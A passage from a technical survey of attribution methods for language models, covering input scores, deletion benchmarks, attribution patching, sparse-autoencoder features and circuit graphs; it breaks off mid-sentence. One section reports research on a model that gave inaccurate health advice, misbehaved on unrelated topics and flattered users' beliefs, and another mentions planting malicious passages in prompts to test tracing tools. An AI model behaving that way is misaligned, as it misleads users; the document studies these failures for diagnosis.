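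Adding other features does not remove the problem, because the models can ignore them, and linearity and completeness then give them scores of zero in both cases. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any two claims and any score, because one can always adjust the slope outside the range to produce that score. A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

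The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost every test, Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to chance at identifying which way to move a feature or whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images. The study did not test language models.

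The theorem does not directly cover a word that can only be present or absent, because the reference is then the only alternative to the actual input. But a similar problem remains, because each word's Shapley value is ½ for both p and q, even though deleting one word changes only q's output.

### Narrower questions and more queries

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because a linear explanation obviously cannot capture a highly non-linear model. But model B has only two straight pieces, so it is not highly non-linear. *Sum-of-Parts* recommends scoring groups of features instead. A group's score correctly gives the effect of removing the whole group, but it does not show what each member does. For example, a pair of words gets a score of 1 whether either word is enough to produce the output or both are needed.

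Bilodeau and colleagues suggest two ways around their result, one of which is to ask a narrower question. They state that for a small enough δ, the gradient can always distinguish a model whose output changes by at most δε/2 within the range from one whose output changes by more than δε. But in their proof they choose δ separately for each model. For any fixed δ, a model that is flat at x and then rises steeply within the range has the same zero gradient as a constant model. The guarantee therefore needs a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. If that rate is at most M, any δ up to ε/(2M) is small enough. The guarantee is of little use for text, because replacing one word with another usually moves the embedding much further than that.

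The other option is to run the model on more inputs. If a model's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 random queries are enough to detect, with over 90 per cent probability, whether changes of up to 5 per cent in ten features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The 20,000 figure is consistent with each query having a 0.4 chance per feature of landing close enough to reveal the effect. On that assumption, 20 features would take about 200 million queries.

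Querying works better for text when the question is specific. One extra run shows what happens if a given sentence is deleted, and no attribution score can improve on that answer. Finding out which sentences can replace each other takes many more runs. Removing each possible pair of the 98 sentences in ContextCite's Antarctica example would take 4,753. Attribution scores could still help choose which pairs to try first.

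## How input attributions are tested

Several attribution methods satisfy the same axioms but give different scores, so researchers also compare them by experiment. Because nobody knows the correct scores for a real model, an experiment can only check for a property that correct scores should have. The choice of property is often debatable, and a good attribution can fail a test that a bad one passes.

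### Deleting the highest-scoring words

The most common tests take words out of the input and check whether the output reacts as the scores imply. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, uses two tests of this kind. If r stands for the highest-scoring words of a text x, and p(y | x) for the probability of the model's original output y, then

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

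sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | only r)

A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because the output depends on the words in r, and low sufficiency, because those words alone almost reproduce the output. Suppose the probability of "are" is 0.9 after the whole fragment, 0.3 without "keys" and 0.7 after "keys" alone. An attribution that ranks "keys" first then has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.2.

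A deletion curve avoids having to choose how many words r contains. It removes words one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and averages the probability along the way. Removing three words might lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1 under one ranking, and from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.3 and then 0.1 under another. The averages are 0.375 and 0.525, and the lower one is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the words in the same order.

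Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores depend on the model as much as on the attribution. The function p needs only one of two words, so its output doesn't change when the top word is removed or when only that word is kept. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0, the worst possible value, and sufficiency is 0, the best. The function q needs both words, so both scores are 1, which is the best value for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency. The Shapley values are (½, ½) for both functions, which is correct each time. It therefore makes sense to use these scores to compare methods on the same model and inputs, but a single score doesn't show how good an attribution is.

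Deletion tests also have the problem that removing words leaves text unlike anything in the model's training data. A bad attribution can pass by ranking highly the words whose removal changes the output most, even if the model didn't rely on them in the original text.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) contains good evidence that this happens. When every word of an input is masked, no information is left, and the best a classifier can do is choose the most common class. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, so they must have treated the masks themselves as evidence.

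A method can also do well on a test because the two work in similar ways. Huang and Chan point out that value zeroing should in theory be unbeatable on deletion curves that measure probability, since it scores words by the effect of zeroing them. Trinh and colleagues make the same point about methods that trace an answer to passages in the prompt. They tested Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several passages. Removing the passage ranked highest by AttriBoT (the fast approximation of leave-one-out) lowered the log-probability of the response by 92, compared with 45 for ContextCite. ContextCite did slightly better, at 0.87 to 0.85, at predicting the effect of random removals, a test that suits its design. On Llama 3 8B, though, ContextCite won both tests, probably because AttriBoT only approximates leave-one-out.

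### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Deletion curves use only the order of the scores. In 2024, Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, proposed two tests that also use the size of the scores. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, and each word's score is used as the probability of keeping that word. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in about nine out of ten random versions of the text, and its embedding is set to zero in the rest.

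The tests then measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance:

D = √[ ½ Σ (√p − √p′)² ]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, p is a token's original probability and p′ its new one. Let D₀ be the distance for a text in which all embeddings are zero, D(kept) the distance when words stay with probability sᵢ, and D(removed) the distance when they stay with probability 1 − sᵢ, so that high-scoring words tend to go. Then

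Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D(kept)) / D₀

Soft-NC = D(removed) / D₀

NS stands for normalized sufficiency and NC for normalized comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. Suppose a model can only choose between "are" and "is". It gives "are" a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.5 on the all-zero text, 0.8 when the high-scoring words tend to stay and 0.3 when they tend to go. The distances of the last three outputs from the full-text output are 0.32, 0.10 and 0.46, which gives a Soft-NS of 0.69 and a Soft-NC of about 1.4. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because misleading words that remain may move the output further than removing all the text does.

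Zhao and Shan intended these tests to address the problem of damaged text. The tests solve it only partly at best, because every random version still has zeros in place of words, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text.

Huang and Chan found a more specific flaw in 2026. Suppose one method gives four words the scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6) and another gives them (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so both rank the words identically. The sufficiency test keeps an average of 3 words for the first method and 1 for the second, because the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. The comprehensiveness test removes more words for the first method, so that method has an advantage in both tests.

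The effect is large in practice. On IMDb film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a Soft-NS of 0.132. Attention weights, value zeroing and four gradient-based methods kept only 8 to 21 words and reached 0.032 to 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did better than random, with a Soft-NS of 0.138 and 62 words kept.

Their correction, π-Soft, raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

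(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. For π = 0.5, the first method in the example needs α ≈ 2.56, which turns its scores into (0.76, 0.56, 0.40, 0.27). The second needs α ≈ 0.48 and gets (0.64, 0.56, 0.46, 0.33). Each now keeps two words on average. They can still get different results, because the first keeps the top word more often. So π-Soft does not test the ranking alone. It also rewards a method for separating important words from unimportant ones by the right amount.

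### The comparison on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets: film reviews (IMDb and SST2), biographies (WikiBio), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions about short stories (TellMeWhy). They repeated each test for 19 values of π between 0.05 and 0.95 and reported the area under the resulting curve. DeepLIFT, one of the methods in the table, is related to relevance propagation and compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

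| Method | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
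| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Random scores now come last on sufficiency, as they should. Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, which Huang and Chan take as evidence that it is good at finding everything the model used.

Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama comes from BoolQ, where values run from 1.6 to 2.4 and dominate the average. Without that dataset, its average is 0.55, slightly below attention weights and value zeroing at 0.57. On Mistral, it has the best average without coming first on any dataset, and random scores beat every method on SST2. Huang and Chan also used the same tests to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each model and dataset, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

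No method has the best sufficiency score on every dataset. On Llama, attention weights came first on IMDb, value zeroing on SST2, the plain gradient on BoolQ and integrated gradients on TellMeWhy, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT tied for first on WikiBio. The methods' average scores differ by less than 0.02 on either model, excluding ReAGent, which was run in a reduced version to save computation.

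Huang and Chan explain the different results on the two tests by how the methods distribute their scores. Input × gradient concentrates them on a few words, so it tends to find a small set of words that nearly reproduces the output. Grad-ELLM spreads them more widely, which helps when the test requires removing everything relevant. But most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when more than half of the words were kept. Either the models need much of the surrounding text to do the task at all, or the methods put the top few words in the wrong order. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

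The best method also depends on the type of test. When Huang and Chan removed words in order of their scores and counted how often the predicted class changed, value zeroing did best on Llama and attention weights did best on Mistral. When they added words instead, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient did best. In another version of π-Soft, they kept the attention weights from the original text, so that removing a word could not change where the model attended. Value zeroing then had the best comprehensiveness on Llama. A claim that one method is the most faithful is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

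### Planted answers

Researchers can test an attribution method by training a model to rely on a particular word, so that they know what a faithful attribution should highlight. They insert a rare word into training examples as a shortcut that predicts the label, train the model, and check that adding the word to new texts changes the prediction. The method passes if it ranks the planted word first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings et al., 2022) developed this into a protocol, applied it to BERT and an older recurrent network, and found that some popular versions of the methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts.

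This avoids the need to interpret damaged text, but the known answer covers only which word should rank first. It doesn't include how much credit that word deserves or how the other words should rank. A method may also be good at finding a single rare word with a huge effect but bad at finding the weaker, overlapping cues in ordinary text.

On current models, researchers more often plant text in the prompt, since this requires no training. For example, Wang and colleagues used malicious passages to test TracLLM. Leave-one-out did badly there, probably because no single passage was necessary for the answer. If so, its low scores were correct, since it measures the effect of removing one passage, but the test required finding every passage that could have caused the answer.

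### Controlling what the model already knows

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues published a study that controlled the model's knowledge as well as its prompt. Their dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages come from a collection used for fine-tuning and three from a collection held back. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance and joined the selected ones, in random order, into one continuous text. The source of each passage shows whether fine-tuning covered it, although the models could have seen either collection in their original training.

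The study first tests attributions on the models before fine-tuning. It compares their accuracy with no passages, with all six, with only the k highest-scoring ones, and with all except those k.

utility = [acc(top k) − acc(none)] / [acc(all) − acc(none)]

removal impact = [acc(all) − acc(all except top k)] / [acc(all) − acc(none)]

Utility and removal impact are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that use accuracy instead of probabilities. Suppose accuracy is 40 per cent without passages, 60 per cent with all of them, 55 per cent with only the top k and 50 per cent with all but the top k. Utility is then 0.75 and removal impact is 0.5. Trinh and colleagues combine the two as the square root of their product, which is 0.61 here. The table shows their results for Qwen3 32B with k = 3.

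| Method | Utility | Removal impact | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| AttriBoT | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| TokenShapley | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| TracLLM | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

The three passages selected by TracLLM recovered the whole gain in accuracy, but removing them lost less than half of it, presumably because the other three passages could supply much of the same information, as with the function p. TracLLM had the highest combined score in seven of the nine combinations of model and k.

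Some of the numbers look noisy, however. On Llama 3 8B, removing TracLLM's top passage eliminated 75 per cent of the gain in accuracy, but removing its top two eliminated only 38 per cent. On the same model, adding a third passage to TokenShapley's top two lowered its utility from 0.59 to 0.30. Extra passages can mislead a model, but differences this large may also mean that the gain was small and that a few questions had a large effect on the ratios.

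For the second part, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned the models and tested whether the scores could also be used to identify the source of the model's knowledge. They assumed that a relevant passage with a low score contained something the model already knew, and labelled each passage as new or already learned on that basis. They tested the labels on questions that a model could answer without passages only after fine-tuning. About half of the labels were correct, no better than guessing, and the best method reached 52 per cent on Llama 3 8B.

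This negative result is useful, but it depends on both the methods and the labelling rule. The rule does not account for the fact that a relevant passage could get a low score because another passage contains the same information.

### Randomising the model

An attribution is supposed to explain a particular trained model, so it should change if the model's weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomized the trained weights layer by layer and compared the heat maps. Some methods produced nearly the same map for the randomized model as for the trained one. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which made them look convincing.

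Zafar and colleagues (2021) reported similar problems for text in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They compared attributions from trained classifiers with those from random ones, and attributions from trained classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Neither comparison gave the results expected of faithful attributions. The second result is harder to interpret, because two training runs can produce models that rely on different words.

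Failing the first check is a serious warning, but passing it proves little, because a method that used the model's weights to generate random scores would pass easily. A correct attribution can also stay the same when only part of the model is randomized. Suppose a model computes 3x₁ + x₂ and multiplies the result by a final weight w. Changing w from 1 to −2 changes the gradient from (3, 1) to (−6, −2). A heat map that ignores signs would still show x₁ as three times as important as x₂, which is correct for both models.

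### Human judgements and brain recordings

ERASER also includes passages that people marked as the reasons for a label, and researchers can score a method by how well its top words match them. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a review classifier has learned a planted shortcut, a perfect attribution highlights the planted word, which doesn't match the marked passages. A method that always highlights emotional words would score well without examining the model.

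Examples chosen to show that a method works are weak evidence that its attributions reflect what the model did. Huang and Chan show a negative review containing the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM highlights the whole phrase, while other methods tend to highlight "positive" or words near it. Grad-ELLM's explanation makes more sense to a reader, but the example alone doesn't show that the model combined the three words.

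Input attributions can be tested against brain recordings instead of people's opinions. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain, from 147 people who had listened to stories. They moved a ten-word window through each story and scored how much each word in the window contributed to the next word predicted by GPT-2, Phi-2 or Llama 2 7B. They then tested how well a linear model could predict brain activity from these scores.

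Scores from the plain gradient and gradient × input predicted brain activity better than scores from integrated gradients or erasing words. The fit was best in the part of the brain that first processes sound, where the correlation reached about 60 per cent of the maximum that differences between listeners allow. The scores also predicted some activity that the sound and speech rate could not account for.

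None of this shows that the two gradient methods describe the language models more accurately. If a model uses words differently from a human listener, faithful scores should predict brain activity badly. A good fit can also have an uninteresting cause. Rahimi and colleagues calculated separate scores for each layer, and those for the last layer fitted activity across much of the brain. But those scores were almost entirely concentrated on the most recent word, whatever it was, so they recorded little more than how fast words arrived. They conclude that a match with brain activity should not count as validation without an independent account of what the scores contain.

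### Training models on masked inputs

Including damaged text in training removes the problem it causes in testing. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* does this by fine-tuning on a mix of complete examples and examples with random words masked, which makes any combination of masked words a familiar kind of input. On fully masked texts, the classifiers no longer did worse than always choosing the most common class. They lost no accuracy on ordinary texts and sometimes gained a little. Fine-tuning took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and training was unstable on the bAbI-2 and bAbI-3 tasks.

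Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend this from fine-tuning to the whole of training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. In training, it sees texts with anything from none to all of the tokens masked and learns to restore them, so a mask comes to mean that a position holds no information. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires that the scores predict the effect of a change to the input within a stated tolerance ξ:

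| observed change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

The second, validity, requires that the changed input is of a kind that the model met in training.

Masked training ensures validity for inputs in which some tokens are masked, but not for the attributions that Steerling-8B provides. Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the change in the logit when a mask replaces the token, but they calculate it with integrated gradients along a path from the mask's embedding, the reference input, to the token's own. Training covers only the two ends of this path, because a token is either masked or not. This contradicts their argument that the path runs through states that occur in training.

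Attribution scores can also differ from the effect of masking when the reference input is perfect. With p, replacing either word alone with its reference changes nothing, but integrated gradients gives each word a score of ½. Checking agreement therefore requires a separate test that compares the scores with the measured effect of masking each token. Madsen and colleagues' four interpretability metrics do not make this comparison, since they all concern concepts inside the model.

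On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That suggests a moderate loss of performance at most, but it does not isolate the effect of masking. The main experiments on performance loss compare models of the same type with and without a layer of named concepts. They found a small, fixed penalty for that layer, but they do not show much about how far choosing a diffusion model over one that writes from left to right lowers performance. Masked training also cannot validate a deletion test on a model that has already been trained without it, because retraining that model produces a new one, which may rely on different words.

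Masked training also affects what a deletion test measures. A model that has learned to restore missing words will use the remaining clues, such as "These" in "These keys next to the counter". Masking "keys" then measures only what that word adds to the others. This corresponds to the conditional definition of removal, not the interventional one.

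## Attribution to features inside the model

Scores for words do not show what the model did with those words on the way to its prediction. To find out, researchers attribute the target score to features inside the model. Activation patching measures the effect of such a feature exactly. If m is the target score and a is the feature's value on the base input, then

effect = m(base input, with a set to its source value) − m(base input)

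This effect was −5.77 for the 18 neurons and one attention head that Yao and colleagues patched at the same time. Measuring every feature separately takes one run per feature. Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons at each token position, so measuring them all for the six words of "The keys next to the counter" would take almost 800,000 runs.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It treats the target score as a straight line around the feature's base value, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

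m(source value) ≈ m(base value) + (source value − base value) × ∂m/∂a

Subtracting m(base value) from both sides gives the estimate:

effect ≈ (source value − base value) × ∂m/∂a

The method takes one run on the source input to get the source values, and one run on the base input, followed by a backward pass, to get the base values and the gradients for every feature in the model. Zhang and colleagues group the method with input × gradient, which uses the same formula but sets the source value to zero and reverses the sign.

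Like input × gradient, attribution patching is unreliable if the slope changes between the two values. Suppose m = min(a, 1) and a patch changes a from 3 to 0. The true effect is 0 − 1 = −1, but the slope at a = 3 is zero, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. If the patch instead changes a from 0 to 3, the slope at a = 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3, although the true effect is 1.

Integrated gradients corrects both errors. From 3 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first two thirds and 1 for the last third, so the average is ⅓ and the estimate is (0 − 3) × ⅓ = −1. The estimate is less exact when the slope is averaged over only a few points. Five evenly spaced points at 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3 give an average slope of 0.4 and an estimate of −1.2.

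Mueller and colleagues describe two ways to do this in a language model. The "activations" version moves a layer's internal values step by step between their values on the two inputs, and repeats this for every layer. The "inputs" version moves only the word embeddings and lets the model compute everything that follows. With five steps and 16 layers, the "activations" version needs about 80 runs and the "inputs" version about 5.

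### The attribution of an SAE feature

If SAE feature i has the value zᵢ and the direction dᵢ, changing its value to zᵢ′ adds (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ to the hidden vector h. The attribution is therefore

effect ≈ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) × (dᵢ · ∂m/∂h)

and a feature that is active at several positions gets the sum over those positions. In the earlier example, h was (1.2, 1.7), and the SAE kept one feature with the value 2.08 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of m is (1, 0.5), then the dot product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and setting the feature to zero should lower the target score by about 2.08.

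The dot product measures the model's sensitivity to a feature, and it can be large even when the feature is inactive on this text. Such a feature would be useful for steering, but it cannot have helped produce the output. Multiplying by the change in value makes its attribution zero, because ablating an inactive feature does not change its value.

OpenAI has used this kind of score to look for the causes of unwanted behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then behaved badly on unrelated topics too. "Misaligned" in the title refers to the model's conduct. Their SAE had about two million features, too many to test one by one.

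They took prompts to which the model sometimes responded well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs of good and bad completions. For each completion, they scored direction dᵢ at token t of the prompt by

δ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the hidden vector at that token, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss (the negative log-probability of the completion). A positive score means that moving the hidden vector back to its average along dᵢ should make the completion less likely. They averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the good completion's score from the bad one's, which removes whatever the two completions have in common. Finally, they averaged the differences over the pairs.

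This formula uses the dot product of dᵢ with the whole hidden vector rather than the value that the SAE's encoder assigns to the feature, and the two can differ. In the example above, the direction (1, 0) has a dot product of 1.2 with h, although the SAE set that feature to zero. The formula therefore scores the directions in the dictionary, and a direction can score highly on a text where its SAE feature is zero.

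Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with each of the 100 features with the highest attribution scores and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. They did the same with 100 features chosen by their earlier method, which selects the features whose activity differs most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the features chosen by attribution could reduce misbehaviour in the misaligned model or cause it in the aligned one, and their average effect was larger. They found the same result, using 148 pairs, for a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs.

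One feature had the highest attribution in both cases. It activates on emotionally charged political argument and promotes tokens such as "outrage" and "screaming". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent, more than any other feature tested. Steering alone would be weak evidence that the misaligned model used this feature, because pushing any model towards violent rhetoric could well earn it a bad grade. The attribution also indicates that the feature's direction was already present on the prompts and favoured the bad completions over the good ones. This is still an estimate, because the study did not ablate the feature on those prompts and measure the change in the completions' probabilities.

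### Attribution graphs

A list of important features does not show how they work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, March 2025) graphs the connections between features for a single prompt. The method first replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In Anthropic's version, each feature reads the hidden vector at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

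The replacement model is imperfect, so two adjustments make it match the original model on the prompt being studied. It reuses the attention weights and layer normalisation divisors from the original model's run, and it adds back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder did not predict. The added parts appear in the graph as error nodes.

With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The input to feature t, before its own nonlinear function, is

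input(t) = Σ aₛwₛₜ + error terms + constant

where aₛ is the value of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. The edge from s to t gets the weight aₛwₛₜ. Unlike attribution patching, this is exact for the replacement model, because there is no curve to approximate. The same sum applies to the target score. With invented numbers, a "plural noun" feature at "keys" might add 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 to the preference for "are", a "singular noun" feature at "counter" might add 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4, and the error nodes might add 1.0. The total is 3, but a third of it has no explanation.

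The full graph is too large to read. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly, and people then group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it provides only hypotheses about the original. Anthropic tested these hypotheses by suppressing or amplifying features in the original model. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

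Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Most of its published cases come from that quarter, so they are not representative. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show that information about "keys" reached the last token, but not why an attention head attended to that word, which is a large part of explaining subject-verb agreement.

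### A benchmark for circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to account for its behaviour on a task. *MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has a track that compares methods of finding circuits. Each method scores the connections between components, called edges, and the highest-scoring ones form the circuit. The test sets everything outside the circuit to its value on a source input and measures how much of the behaviour remains:

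f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, −3 when every component has its source value, and 1.5 for the circuit, then f is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

Because f depends on circuit size, the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of all edges, and combines the results into two metrics.

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f. Higher is better. It rewards finding the components that help the model give the right answer, and it can exceed 1, because a circuit without the components that work against the answer may outperform the full model.
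- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best. It rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including the parts that lower its performance.

Random circuits score close to a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 50 per cent of the edges and everything with 100 per cent.

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours that the prompt answers, and school science questions. No one knows the true circuit in these models, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a small six-layer transformer to complete the name sentences using a circuit they specified. For that model they report AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the true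 circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, names, CMD | GPT-2, names, CPR | Qwen, names, CMD | Qwen, names, CPR | Llama, harder science, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
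| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of vector entries | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

The inputs version of integrated gradients did best on average on both metrics. It did much better than plain attribution patching on Qwen's name sentences, but on the harder science questions plain attribution patching was slightly better and the activations version was clearly worse. Scoring individual entries of a component's output instead of edges did badly throughout, probably because including an entry also includes its share of every outgoing edge, which uses up the permitted size.

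Exact patching of edges was the best method for GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. One reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow; they left out any method that took more than a week. The other reason is that it measures edges one at a time, whereas the test removes many together. If two edges carry the same information, like the two words in the function p, each correctly gets a score of zero, so a circuit built from the highest-scoring edges omits both and fails.

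Integrated gradients gives each of these edges ½ and so keeps them, which could explain its advantage. Plain attribution patching would also give them zero, so redundancy cannot explain why it too beat exact patching on Qwen's CMD and on the known circuit. Considering edges jointly does not always work well either. Uniform gradient sampling, which trains a mask over all edges at once, matched the best methods on GPT-2's name sentences, but its CMD on Qwen's colour questions was 0.20, compared with 0.05 and 0.08 for the two versions of integrated gradients.

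The scores are less informative about small circuits, which are the only ones a person could read. Both metrics weight each size range by its width, so circuits with under 1 per cent of the edges have almost no effect on the scores. A method that recovered nothing at 1 per cent and everything from 2 per cent onwards would have a CMD of about 0.014, which would look nearly perfect in the table.

### Scores that explain a probe

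Two studies from October 2026 compared scores for SAE features with the effects of changing those features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested integrated gradients, input × gradient, and Shapley values, which the SHAP software library computes. The study used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7, and sentences from film reviews.

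The scores explained the predictions of two probes, not GPT-2's output. The probes were separate classifiers that predicted from the SAE features at the last token whether a review was positive. One was linear and had an accuracy of 76 per cent. The other was a small neural network with an accuracy of 74 per cent, which used only the 116 features that were active on at least 5 per cent of sentences and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe. In the interventions, which acted on GPT-2 itself, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each of the 116 features at the last token and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

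The table gives the rank correlations between the averaged scores and the measured effects, first using their absolute values and then including their signs. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Shapley values (identical to both gradient methods) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
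| Linear | The probe's weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | Shapley values | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Input × gradient | 0.197 | −0.031 |

For the neural network, the three attribution methods agreed with one another far better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence of faithfulness. But the weak correlations do not show that the methods failed. Shapley values are exact for a linear probe, so the mismatch must come from elsewhere. GPT-2 might not use a feature the way a classifier trained on human labels does.

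Averaging probably explains why the scores did not predict the direction of a feature's effect. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean on 2,000 test sentences and its mean on 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the true difference is zero and the sign of the score depends on chance. For example, with a weight of 2, a test mean of 0.30 and a reference mean of 0.31, the score is −0.02, even though the feature raises the probe's output. The weight's sign does not depend on these samples, and the weights did predict direction.

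Scores for single sentences avoid this problem. Among the features active in a sentence, the linear probe's single-sentence scores had an average correlation of 0.144 with the direction of ablation effects, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. Single-sentence scores were no better at predicting the size of the effects, and for the neural network they were clearly worse, with a correlation of 0.077 compared with 0.371 for the averaged scores.

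Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits and checked whether the features with high scores were the ones whose activity had changed. The AUROC was 0.79 when the edit added a phrase like "it was wonderful", but 0.52, close to guessing, when it deleted the only emotional word. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler explanation is that, in the edited sentence, a feature the deletion switched off looks the same as one that was never on.

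### Scores that explain the model

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, computed attributions from the gradient of the language model's output, the log-probability of the correct answer. They compared how well these attributions and probe coefficients predict the effect of changing a feature. A probe coefficient here is the slope from regressing the model's output on the feature's strength at the last token, across prompts.

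A slope of this kind can be completely wrong about an intervention. In an example from the paper, two entries of the hidden vector are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first entry gives a slope of 1, but changing the first entry alone does nothing. Observing more prompts would not help, because they never separate the two entries. Guo and colleagues prove a general version: if an intervention moves the hidden vector in a direction in which it never varies across the observed prompts, those observations are compatible with any first-order effect, positive or negative. In their data, over 99.9 per cent of a typical steering change lay outside the range of directions that a group of comparable prompts covered. They also split the gap exactly into three parts:

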